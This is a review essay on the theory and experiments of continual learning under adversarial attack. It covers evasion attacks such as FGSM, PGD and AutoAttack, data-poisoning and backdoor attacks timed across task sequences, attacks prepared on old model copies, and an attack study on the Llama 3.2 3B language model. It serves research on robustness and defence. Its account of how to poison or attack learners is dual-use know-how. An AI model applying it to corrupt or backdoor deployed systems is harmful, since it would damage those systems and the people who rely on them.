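# The theory of continual learning under adversarial attack: why continual learners are vulnerable and what can be guaranteed

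## Continual learning and the ways an adversary can attack it

Continual learning trains a machine learning model on a sequence of tasks, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. The model should learn each new task and still perform the old ones. Neural networks do this badly by default, because training on new data tends to erase what they learned from old data. Most research on this problem assumes that nobody tampers with the data. A smaller body of work drops that assumption, and its experiments show that an adversary can make a continual learner fail on earlier tasks, either by altering the model's inputs or by corrupting the data of later tasks. Researchers who ran one set of these experiments called for theoretical work in 2022, but there is still no general theory.

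### The task sequence and forgetting

A continual learner trains on a sequence of tasks. While it trains on task t, it can use all of that task's data, but nothing from earlier tasks except, in some methods, a small store of saved examples. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that when new data arrive, practitioners in industry tend to retrain the entire network from scratch on everything. This is expensive for large models, and avoiding the expense is a major reason to accept limited access to earlier data.

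Forgetting comes from the way networks learn. Training on task 1 moves the weights, the adjustable numbers in the network, to values at which the loss (a measure of error) is low for task 1. Training on task 2 then moves the same weights to lower the loss on task 2, and nothing in the procedure keeps the loss on task 1 from rising. The many small changes do not mostly cancel out, contrary to what Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network the single-digit additions that involve a one, and then those that involve a two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones properly. The effect is called catastrophic forgetting because people forget far less. It is not caused by a lack of capacity, since a network trained on both sets of data mixed together can learn both.

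Here, forgetting means the drop in a model's accuracy on an earlier task, measured on unaltered inputs, as it learns later tasks. Average accuracy can hide forgetting, because a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second because it never learned the second.

### Three scenarios

How hard it is to avoid forgetting depends heavily on what the model receives at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios. Split MNIST, a standard toy problem, shows how they differ. It divides the MNIST collection of handwritten digit images into five tasks of two digits each.

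In task-incremental learning, the model receives the image and the task's identity, and only has to choose between that task's two digits. In domain-incremental learning, every task has the same possible answers, and the model does not receive the task's identity. For example, it might have to classify a digit as even or odd, whichever pair the digit came from. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all ten digits, so it has to distinguish a 1 from a 2 even if the two never appeared in the same task.

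The scenario also changes the adversary's options. A class-incremental learner gains new classes with every task, which gives an attacker more wrong classes to target when perturbing an input from an earlier task. For example, an attacker can push an image of a 1 towards the class "8", even if the model learned to recognise 1s before that class was added.

### How continual learners protect old tasks

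Regularisation-based methods add a penalty for moving the weights away from their earlier values. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the work of Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A, while training on task B, EWC minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B alone, θᵢ is the i-th weight, θᵢᴬ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. Fᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. Near a minimum, it approximates how sharply the loss on task A curves as θᵢ changes. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on the weights that mattered more to task A.

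The formula comes from Bayes' rule, under which task A's data affect the final weights only through the probability distribution over weights given those data. That distribution cannot be computed exactly, so EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights, with precision Fᵢ for weight i. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose either a second penalty or one combined penalty. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that the original derivation covers only two tasks, and that Huszár questioned in 2018 whether it is suitable for more.

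In the penalty's standard form, Fᵢ reflects the loss on unaltered examples of task A. The penalty can therefore be weak on a weight that has little effect on those examples but a large effect on perturbed ones.

Replay trains the model on examples from earlier tasks alongside the current data and adds the two losses together. The examples can come from a memory buffer or from a second model trained to generate them. Replay is perhaps the most widely used approach, and its main drawback is the repeated computation.

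Gradient projection changes the update rather than the loss. Before each step, it removes the parts of the gradient that would interfere with old tasks, typically by projecting the gradient onto the subspace orthogonal to the old tasks' gradients. A looser version, gradient episodic memory, allows any step that does not raise the loss on stored examples.

The most drastic remedy for forgetting is to give each task its own network with separate weights. Later training then cannot change the earlier networks, so nothing is forgotten, but learning one task can no longer improve performance on another. The right network must also be selected for each input, so on its own the approach works only when the input comes with the task's identity.

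Van de Ven and colleagues compared methods of all these kinds on Split MNIST. The percentages below are final accuracies, averaged over the five tasks. Stored replay and A-GEM, an efficient variant of gradient episodic memory, each kept 100 examples per class.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
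| A-GEM | 98.54 | 87.67 | 65.10 |
| Stored replay | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
| Separate networks | 99.57 | – | – |
| All data at once | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |

EWC comes close to the ceiling in the first column and barely beats no protection in the last. According to van de Ven and colleagues, it probably does poorly there because a penalty on weights gives the model no way to compare classes it never saw together. Split CIFAR-100, a harder benchmark of small colour photographs, shows the same pattern: EWC scored 76.34%, 21.65% and 8.24% across the three scenarios. A claim that a method is robust or fragile therefore means little unless it specifies the scenario, because an attacker can do little further damage to a model that is only 20% accurate on clean inputs.

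### Attacks on inputs

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that the model makes a mistake. The size of the change is at most ε in some stated norm. For images, this is usually the maximum norm, ℓ∞, under which no pixel may change by more than ε.

The simplest way to find one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It computes how the loss L changes with each pixel of the input x, whose correct label is y, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

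x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude step works. Suppose the model has n weights with average magnitude m, and computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Adding ε to each input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from each input with a negative weight raises the sum by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the output. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that ordinary networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, their MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

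FGSM takes one step, and its purpose was speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses; it does not look for the best perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one it applies a projection Π, which moves the result back to the nearest point within ε of the original input:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)))

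The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to maximise the model's loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch and updates the weights on the results. The choice of attack matters. Goodfellow and colleagues trained against FGSM and cut their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that, for large ε, networks trained this way had no robustness against PGD. They also found that robust training needs more network capacity than ordinary training. A small network that could learn the task from ordinary data predicted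 the same class for every input when trained with PGD. A continual learner has to fit many tasks into one network, so adversarial training may be hard to combine with continual learning.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. No attack can try them all, so an attack experiment gives only an upper estimate, which a stronger attack can lower. For example, an adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The same network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

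PGD can also fail badly when a network is extremely confident, because the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow, even if a damaging perturbation exists. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a test suite designed to catch such cases. It combines two self-tuning versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and one that searches at random without gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Across 49 published models with deterministic defences, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Robust accuracy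 reported for continual learners may likewise be too high if it was measured only with FGSM or a few steps of PGD.

### Attacks on training data, and the choice of when to strike

All of these are evasion attacks, which alter the inputs given to a trained model without changing its training. A poisoning attack alters the training data, so that the model learns the wrong thing and then fails on inputs that may be ordinary. Backdoor attacks are poisoning attacks that train the model to err whenever a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input.

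NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker lacks them and may have to prepare perturbations on a substitute model, hoping they also work on the target. White-box access made seven-step PGD more effective against the CIFAR-10 network above. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attacker used the network itself, but only to 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy.

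Continual learning gives an attacker more to know about and more to tamper with. The attacker may know the method that protects old tasks, or have access to the replay buffer. *Amnesia* (2026) draws attention to the sampler, which picks the stored examples the model rehearses, because an attacker who controls it can change what the model remembers. An attacker could also reorder the tasks so that they interfere more with one another.

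When tasks arrive in sequence, an attacker must also choose which task to attack and when. An evasion attacker can perturb inputs from task 1 just after the model has learned it, or wait until the model has learned ten more tasks and its weights have changed. A poisoning attacker chooses both which task's data to poison and which task to harm, and these need not be the same. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) separates the poisoned task from the victim task. The victim can be an earlier task that the attacker wants the model to forget, or a later one that the attacker wants to make harder to learn. In one of the paper's attacks, the attacker labels images of a 2 as 9 before the model has seen any nines, so that the real nines are harder to learn when they arrive. Such an attack may go unnoticed while the model is training on the poisoned task, because it harms performance on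 data the model has not yet seen. The attacker needs the data of at least one task and at least one label from another. The stronger, gradient-based versions also require access to the model and its continual learning method, or a good approximation of them.

An adversary can also poison many tasks, biasing the model a little each time to steer where it ends up in the long run. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) treats this danger as specific to continual learning. In the setting of *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026), part of every task's training data is corrupt and the learner cannot access any earlier data, so it cannot check for damage against a clean copy of task 1.

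### Measuring the damage to an old task

The robust accuracy on task s after the model has learned task t is A(t,s,ε), where t ≥ s and ε is the largest perturbation allowed. A(t,s,0) is the accuracy on clean inputs. Forgetting is the drop from A(s,s,0) to A(t,s,0), and forgetting of robustness is the drop from A(s,s,ε) to A(t,s,ε).

The two are connected through the gap between clean and robust accuracy,

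G(t,s,ε) = A(t,s,0) − A(t,s,ε)

Since robust accuracy is clean accuracy minus the gap, its fall splits exactly into two parts:

A(s,s,ε) − A(t,s,ε) = [A(s,s,0) − A(t,s,0)] + [G(t,s,ε) − G(s,s,ε)]

The first bracket is forgetting, measured as the loss of clean accuracy, and the second is growth in the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Suppose a model's accuracy on task 1 is 90% on clean inputs and 60% under attack just after learning the task, and 80% and 30% after learning several more tasks. Robust accuracy has fallen by 30 points. Forgetting accounts for 10 of those points, and the widening of the gap from 30 points to 50 accounts for the other 20. A method that prevented all loss of clean accuracy could still fail to prevent that 20-point loss.

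The gap G is the boundary error on task s. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) used this term in splitting the robust error of single-task models into two parts. An attacker succeeds on an input if the model already gets it wrong, or if the model gets it right but a point within distance ε lies on the other side of the decision boundary. These cases do not overlap, so robust error is the sum of natural error, from the first case, and boundary error, from the second. Boundary error can be large even when clean accuracy is perfect. In the paper's example, a line is cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but its robust accuracy is zero because every point is within ε of a point with the other label.

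Later training could widen the gap by shrinking the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong class. Clean accuracy depends only on whether the margin is positive. If training on task 2 shrinks the margins on task 1 without reversing them, clean accuracy on task 1 does not change and a standard test for forgetting detects nothing, but smaller perturbations become enough to change the answer.

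The split is an accounting identity and needs careful interpretation. Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy on task 1, then forgets the task completely, so that both fall to zero. Robust accuracy falls by 60 points, which is 90 points of forgetting minus the 30 points by which the gap shrank. Growth in the gap is therefore most informative where clean accuracy has not fallen much. The fall in robust accuracy is also hard to measure because attacks overestimate A(t,s,ε) by an unknown amount both before and after the later tasks, and the resulting error can go either way. The measured gap also depends on the attack used, and for the CIFAR-10 network above it is 31.2 points with FGSM and 41.5 with twenty-step PGD.

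The same notation also describes poisoning. ε measures the strength of an evasion attack on fixed weights. Poisoning changes the weights, so it can lower A(t,s,ε) at every ε, including zero.

This leaves three questions. Why are earlier tasks vulnerable, and does whatever causes forgetting also widen the gap? What guarantees are possible for a task whose data are gone, whether certificates (proofs that cover every allowed change) or limits on the damage an adversary can do? What must a theory explain, given two kinds of attack, three scenarios and several families of methods that fail in different ways?

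## Experiments that attack trained models with altered inputs

In *Susceptibility of Continual Learning Against Adversarial Attacks* (posted July 2022, revised October 2023), Khan, Zaidi and colleagues were the first to show that evasion attacks work on continual learners. They trained small networks on MNIST with eight continual learning methods, perturbed the test images and measured how often the networks still classified them correctly.

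### Eight methods on MNIST

Two of the eight methods are EWC and an online version of it that keeps one running penalty. Synaptic intelligence (SI) also penalises changes to important weights, but measures a weight's importance by how much it contributed to the loss. Context-dependent gating (XdG) switches off a different random subset of units for each task. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) labels the current task's images with the old model's predictions and trains the new model to reproduce them. Deep generative replay (DGR), which Khan and colleagues ran in two versions, rehearses generated images. iCaRL stores real images and assigns each input to the class whose stored examples are nearest on average.

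The attacks were FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Each was used in an untargeted form, where any wrong answer counts as a success, and a targeted form, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. The table captions give 20 random seeds per experiment, but the plot descriptions give ten runs.

These are some of the results for untargeted attacks, in per cent:

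| Method and scenario | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, domain-incremental | 78.6 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| SI, domain-incremental | 66.3 | 0.1 | 16.4 |
| DGR, domain-incremental | 96.3 | 1.0 | 18.8 |
| iCaRL, class-incremental | 90.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 |

The figures in the last two columns make sense only as the accuracy that remained, although the original captions describe them as falls in accuracy. A fall of 0.0 points would mean that FGSM did not reduce EWC's accuracy, but the paper concludes that every method is highly vulnerable. iCaRL's result of 10.0% under the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack also fits this reading. If an attacker always succeeds and tries each of the ten digits as the target, the model is correct only when the target is the true digit, which is one time in ten.

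Read this way, FGSM did more damage than PGD in every row. This is the opposite of the expected order, since *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) ranks PGD as the stronger attack. Khan and colleagues may have used different perturbation sizes for the two attacks, or too few steps of PGD. They do not state the perturbation size, ε, so nobody can compare their percentages with results from other experiments.

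The task-incremental results are harder to interpret because the entries could be either falls in accuracy or the accuracy that remained. EWC's entry under untargeted FGSM is 23.6%, against a clean accuracy of 98.5%, so the attack left either 74.9% or 23.6% accuracy. Reading the entries as falls puts the untargeted attacks in the expected order of strength, with Carlini–Wagner reducing nearly every method to zero accuracy. But it also makes targeted PGD more damaging than untargeted PGD for most methods, which is odd because an untargeted attack is easier. These figures are therefore too ambiguous to support any conclusion about how robust the methods are in the task-incremental scenario.

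The clean accuracies are another reason for doubt. Khan and colleagues used the published code and settings from *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) and report that their results matched that paper's. But in the task-incremental scenario they obtained 87.8% with SI and 84.7% with XdG, while van de Ven and Tolias obtained about 99% with both. Khan and colleagues also give domain-incremental results for XdG, even though XdG needs the task's identity, which isn't available in that scenario.

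### Whether older tasks are easier to attack

The most important finding for a theory is that tasks learned earlier were easier to attack than recent ones. Khan and colleagues state this in the text and support it with plots of accuracy by task, but they give no table or statistical test. At least two other causes could produce the same pattern. Ordinary forgetting lowers accuracy on old tasks before any attack begins. Pairs of digits also differ in difficulty, so if 0 and 1 always come first, a difference between the first task and the last may come from the digits. Shuffling the order of the tasks would show whether it does.

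Khan and colleagues conclude that continual learning is especially vulnerable to attack, but they did not attack a network trained on all the digits together or one trained on a single task for comparison. The published code already included joint training as a baseline, so that control would have taken little extra work. Undefended networks also normally fail almost completely under attack, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found on MNIST. The experiments therefore show that protecting a network against forgetting does not make it robust, but they do not show that learning in sequence makes it more fragile.

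Khan and colleagues end the paper by proposing adversarial training during every task. They also suggest studying backdoor attacks on old tasks, and call for theoretical research on how these factors affect the security of continual learning.

### Attacks made on an old copy of the model

An attacker may have only an earlier version of the model. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, tested whether that is enough. They saved the model after each stage of training, made adversarial examples on a saved copy, and gave them to the final model. Success means that the final model classifies the clean image correctly and the perturbed one incorrectly. For a copy from stage a and a final stage T, the success rate is

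ASR(a→T) = #{x : f_T(x) = y and f_T(x′ₐ) ≠ y} / #{x : f_T(x) = y}

Here f_T is the final model, x′ₐ is the image perturbed using the stage-a copy, and x ranges over test images of the classes learned by stage a. Dividing by the number of clean images that the final model classifies correctly excludes mistakes caused by forgetting.

The benchmarks were Split-MNIST, with ε = 0.3, and Split-CIFAR100, which had ten stages of ten classes, with ε = 8/255. Kim and Lee tested four methods, all of which store old examples: iCaRL, GDumb, and two variants of replay called ER-ACE and ER-AML. These are the success rates on Split-CIFAR100, in per cent:

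| Method | FGSM, stage-1 copy | FGSM, final model | AutoAttack, stage-1 copy | AutoAttack, final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 69.7 | 83.6 | 64.8 | 92.8 |
| GDumb | 70.1 | 80.2 | 11.0 | 96.8 |
| ER-ACE | 83.6 | 79.5 | 44.3 | 86.2 |
| ER-AML | 73.2 | 74.5 | 27.3 | 83.5 |

With FGSM, a copy nine stages out of date is almost as useful to the attacker as the current model. (The paper's text attributes the first row's FGSM figures to GDumb, but its table lists them under iCaRL.) PGD gave similar results from the old copy, between 70.2% and 84.0%. AutoAttack is the strongest of the three when it uses the final model but the weakest when it uses the old copy. It is probably weaker from the old copy because it stops at the first perturbation that fools the model it is attacking, which may be only just across that model's decision boundary, whereas FGSM always uses its full perturbation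 allowance.

The stage-1 column covers images from only the first ten classes, while the final-model column covers images from all 100. This probably explains why an old copy of ER-ACE produced a higher FGSM rate than the final model.

On Split-MNIST, the result holds for only one of the four methods, iCaRL. FGSM examples from the first stage fooled its final model 77.4% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a direct attack. For the other three methods, the first-stage examples worked at most 8.7% of the time, and even direct attacks worked only 13% to 19% of the time. These rates are surprisingly low for undefended networks at ε = 0.3, possibly because Kim and Lee rescaled the pixel values before applying ε, which would make the real perturbation smaller.

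### Why old examples still work

Kim and Lee's first explanation is that models from neighbouring stages resemble each other, so the same perturbation pushes an image across the decision boundary in both. They compared each saved copy with the final model by the cosine similarity of the weights and by how closely the internal activations matched on first-stage data. On Split-MNIST, adversarial examples made from more similar copies transferred better. But the more recent copies were also more similar to the final model, and each method contributes only a handful of stages, so the correlation is weak evidence that similarity causes better transfer.

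GDumb is a useful test of this explanation because it trains a new network from scratch at each stage, using a stored, balanced sample of the data. Prabhu, Torr and Dokania designed it in *GDumb* as a simple baseline to question how much progress continual learning had made. As *Rehearsal revealed* (2021) points out, it builds on nothing that the previous model learned, so its stages share an architecture and some stored images but no trained weights. FGSM examples still transferred from its first stage to its last as well as they did for iCaRL, so this transfer does not require inherited weights. Different networks trained on similar data are known to share many adversarial examples.

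The AutoAttack results are more mixed. Attacks from the first stage transferred far less well for GDumb (11.0%) than for the methods that keep training the same network (27.3% to 64.8%), as one would expect if inheritance mattered. But GDumb's transfer rate was higher than those of ER-ACE and ER-AML from the third stage onwards.

Similarity also cannot explain why transfer depends on direction, because the similarity between two models is the same whichever comes first. PGD examples made on iCaRL's stage 4 model fooled its stage 5 model 94.1% of the time, but examples made on stage 5 fooled stage 4 only 84.3% of the time. For all four methods, examples transferred better from stage 4 to stage 5 than the reverse, though for ER-ACE the difference was only one percentage point.

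Kim and Lee therefore add a second explanation, which is that the model gradually loses robustness as it learns more classes. They measured how steeply the loss J rises as the input changes, averaged over N test images:

L_t = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ₓ J(θ_t, xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

On Split-MNIST, L_t grew from stage to stage, as did the curvature of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights. Kim and Lee infer that each new class forces the model to draw finer and steeper boundaries. But L_t can also rise simply because the model is forgetting, since the gradient nearly vanishes on images that a model confidently gets right. And a network that learned all ten digits at once would also need finer boundaries than one that learned eight, so the growth may come from the number of classes rather than from learning them in sequence.

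Kim and Lee also attacked models trained with three defences that adapt adversarial training to class-incremental learning. The defences lowered the attacks' success rates on Split-CIFAR100, but FGSM examples from the ninth stage still succeeded against the final model nearly half the time.

### What an attacker can do with an old copy

Old copies of a model are easier to obtain than the current one. A developer may publish a model and keep later versions private, or ship it on devices that never receive the update. These copies remain available after the model is updated, and an attacker can use them to prepare the attack offline. Monitoring queries to the live model would therefore not detect the attack until it begins.

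An old copy of the model has no outputs for classes added later, so it is mainly useful for attacking the tasks it was trained on, whose data the defender may no longer have.

Experiments on pretrained models point to the same danger after a single update. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) attacked private models for classifying brain recordings (EEG) using only the public encoder they were built on. The attacks transferred, which shows that keeping the final weights secret is not enough to protect a model. *TransferBreaker* (2026) studied speech recognition models privately fine-tuned from a public base model. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses examples made on the current model, left error rates high when the attacks were made on the base model. Training on examples made on the base model worked much better. A continual learner could copy this defence by keeping its old versions and training on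 examples made with each of them. However, protecting an old task would require images from that task to perturb, and the learner has at most a small store of them.

An attacker with only an old copy of the model has less control over which mistake the current model makes. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a first-stage model to create perturbations meant to make the model assign any image to one chosen class. They measured the success rate over ten stages for nine methods on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs. A standard gradient attack averaged 21.6% on CIFAR-100 and 20.8% on ImageNet-100. These averages include the first stage, so an attack that always succeeded there and never afterwards would average 10%. Their own attack, which also uses a public model of images and text,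 averaged 50.1% on CIFAR-100 and 29.7% on ImageNet-100.

These rates are well below Kim and Lee's, even though Liu, Liu and colleagues allowed perturbations four times as large. Their attacker had a harder task, because a single perturbation had to make the model give one particular answer for every image. They left out untargeted attacks, arguing that a large enough perturbation misleads these models anyway. Forgetting can even protect against a targeted attack. The standard attack averaged only 7.3% on the CIFAR-100 model that had no protection against forgetting, probably because that model had largely forgotten the target class, along with most of its other early classes.

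### A pretrained language model

The largest continual learner in these attack experiments is Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with three billion parameters. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained it on six tasks in turn: detecting anger, naming emotions, sorting news by topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, summarising articles and writing headlines. They froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones. Under attack, the plain sequential model's average score fell from 55.21 to 37.47. The scores combine accuracy on the classification tasks with ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference text, on the writing tasks.

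They also measured how far performance on each earlier task fell from when the model learned it to the end of the sequence, with and without attacks. As in the previous section, we can use these measurements to split the fall under attack into ordinary forgetting and growth in the gap. The last column below is the difference between the other two, in points averaged over the first five tasks.

| Method | Fall on clean inputs | Fall under attack | Growth in the gap |
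|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.11 | 7.52 | 5.41 |
| EWC | 2.11 | 8.08 | 5.97 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.27 | 10.78 | 7.51 |
| Replay | 0.07 | 1.81 | 1.74 |

For every method, most of the fall under attack came from the widening gap. Replay limited the damage best, while storing only 40 examples per task. EWC did no better on either measure than using no protection, so these results cannot show whether a penalty that prevents forgetting on clean inputs would also preserve robustness.

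This is the best evidence so far that later training makes old tasks easier to attack. But the attacked scores average five kinds of disturbance, one of which is random noise, so they may be far above the worst case. Three of the others, two versions of PGD and one of FGSM, alter the numerical vectors that represent words inside the model. When Liu, Yu and colleagues mapped vectors perturbed by one step of PGD back to the nearest words, they recovered the original text every time. Someone who can only type text into the model could carry out only the fifth kind, which swaps words for synonyms and adds typing errors.

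### The joint-training control

Comparing a model before and after later tasks shows whether robustness fell. It does not show whether the order of training was responsible. A network that has to handle more tasks may have less capacity left for wide margins on each of them, even if it learns them all at once. Testing this requires a second network with the same architecture, trained on the data of all the tasks together and attacked in the same way with the same ε. Let A_joint(s,ε) be its robust accuracy on task s and G_joint(s,ε) its gap between clean and robust accuracy. The sequential model's shortfall on that task after T tasks is then

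A_joint(s,ε) − A(T,s,ε) = [A_joint(s,0) − A(T,s,0)] + [G(T,s,ε) − G_joint(s,ε)]

The first bracket is the clean accuracy lost by learning in sequence, and the second is the extra fragility caused by learning in sequence. If the second bracket is near zero, the continual learner has only the weakness that all neural networks share. If it is positive and grows with the age of the task, Khan and colleagues were right that older tasks are more fragile. The joint network learns all the tasks together, so any difference between its results on different pairs of digits must come from the digits themselves. A network with lower clean accuracy has less accuracy to lose under attack, so the comparison should also be repeated using only the images that both networks classify correctly when clean.

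None of these experiments reports this comparison in full. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a joint model but show its performance under attack only as points in a plot. The joint model would also be a poor benchmark, because it scored 52.92 on clean inputs, below the sequential model's 55.21. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) gives figures for joint training under attack, including 44.36% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, but its sequence consists of different attacks on the same images. It therefore measures whether a model forgets an old defence when it learns a new one, not how learning new tasks affects performance on old ones.

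Attacks that use an old copy of the model need a different control. The attacker should also make adversarial examples on an independent network with the same architecture, trained from scratch on the same early tasks. If examples from the old copy work better than those from this substitute, the inherited weights give the attacker an advantage. Random noise of the same size should also serve as a baseline, because a model that classifies images of an old class correctly by only a small margin may misclassify them after almost any disturbance.

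## Experiments that train each task to resist attack

Later experiments tested Khan and colleagues' proposal to add adversarial training to continual learning. They show that adversarial training makes the model more robust but also makes it forget faster, and that much of the robustness fades as the model learns new tasks.

### Forgetting of robustness

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) were the first to state that a continual learner forgets robustness. They added adversarial training to iCaRL on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each, with 2,000 stored images. Ordinary iCaRL classified 67.17% of clean images correctly and none under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. With adversarial training, it classified 60.36% of clean images correctly and 16.71% under the same attack.

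They blame the imbalance in the training data. At each stage the model sees every image of the new classes but few of the old, so it fits its decision boundaries to the new ones. To correct this, they mix old and new images in nearly equal shares, choosing images that the model got wrong under attack in the previous pass. This raised clean accuracy to 65.97% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 19.74%. But they measured robustness only over all the classes seen so far, and that average can fall even if the model forgets nothing, because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two.

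*Enhancing Robustness in Incremental Learning with Adversarial Training* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) measured forgetting by comparing each task's accuracy under 20-step PGD just after the model learned it with its accuracy at the end of training. On Split CIFAR-10, with adversarial training alone and no stored images, this accuracy fell by 72.36 points. Most of the drop was ordinary forgetting, since the final model scored only 18.98% on clean images, about what it would get by recognising only the two newest classes.

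Their results on house-number photographs (Split SVHN) show more clearly that accuracy on clean images can rise while robustness falls. Adversarial training alone, again without stored images, ended at 19.10% accuracy on clean images and 10.72% under PGD. Adding a variant of LwF, applied to clean images, raised clean accuracy to 58.02% but lowered accuracy under PGD to 5.01%.

### Why adversarial examples speed up forgetting

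In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (ICCV 2025), Mi, Tang and colleagues measured how much adversarial training adds to ordinary forgetting. They trained a standard image network on Split CIFAR-10 with replay, once on clean images and once on images perturbed at ε = 8/255. In the class-incremental scenario with 200 stored images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 48.80% to 28.18% and increased forgetting from 60.00 to 80.58 points. It also raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.27% to 17.86%. When a network learned all ten classes together, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12.48 points, compared with the 20.62-point drop in continual learning.

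The explanation starts from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Its derivative with respect to zᵢ, the score of class i, is

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i is the correct class, and pᵢ otherwise

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. Each training step therefore pushes down the score of every wrong class in proportion to its probability. For an image from the current task, all the old classes are wrong. An attack on that image moves probability away from the correct class, and some of it can go to old classes. If an old class has a probability of 0.02 on the clean image and 0.40 on the perturbed one, training on the perturbed image pushes its score down twenty times as hard. Stored images push it back up, but there are few of them.

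Cho and colleagues give much the same explanation. In support of it, Mi and colleagues found that perturbed images produced larger gradients than clean ones during training, especially early on. This measurement combines the gradients for all classes, so it does not show how much of the increase affected old ones. Forgetting also rose from 5.00 to 10.23 points in the task-incremental scenario, even though the model compares an old class only with the other class of the same task in that scenario. The suppression of old classes therefore probably does not fully explain the forgetting.

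### A comparison with joint training

Mi and colleagues also ran the control missing from the attack experiments. They adversarially trained a network on all five tasks together. It scored 79.33% on clean images and 50.93% under PGD when choosing among ten classes, and 94.80% and 74.63% when it knew the task. The shortfall of the replay network in robust accuracy then splits into lost clean accuracy and extra fragility, meaning a wider gap between clean and robust accuracy. In percentage points:

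| Scenario and stored images | Shortfall | Lost clean accuracy | Extra fragility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental, 200 | 33.07 | 51.15 | −18.08 |
| Class-incremental, 5,120 | 23.65 | 17.45 | 6.20 |
| Task-incremental, 200 | 30.33 | 10.31 | 20.02 |
| Task-incremental, 5,120 | 18.04 | 3.56 | 14.48 |

In the first row the gap is narrower than in joint training only because the model has so little accuracy to lose. In the task-incremental rows clean accuracy is high, and most of the shortfall is extra fragility. This is good evidence that a network trained in sequence can be more fragile as well as less accurate. But the figures are averages over all five tasks, so we cannot tell from them whether the oldest tasks are the most fragile. Adversarial training also needs more data than ordinary training, so the cause may be a shortage of old images rather than the order of training.

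A continual learner need not be more fragile than a jointly trained network. In the task-incremental scenario, X-DER, a replay method that masks the scores of other tasks' classes during training, had a gap of 19.97 points with 200 stored images, compared with 20.17 for joint training. Its clean accuracy was 14 points lower than the joint network's.
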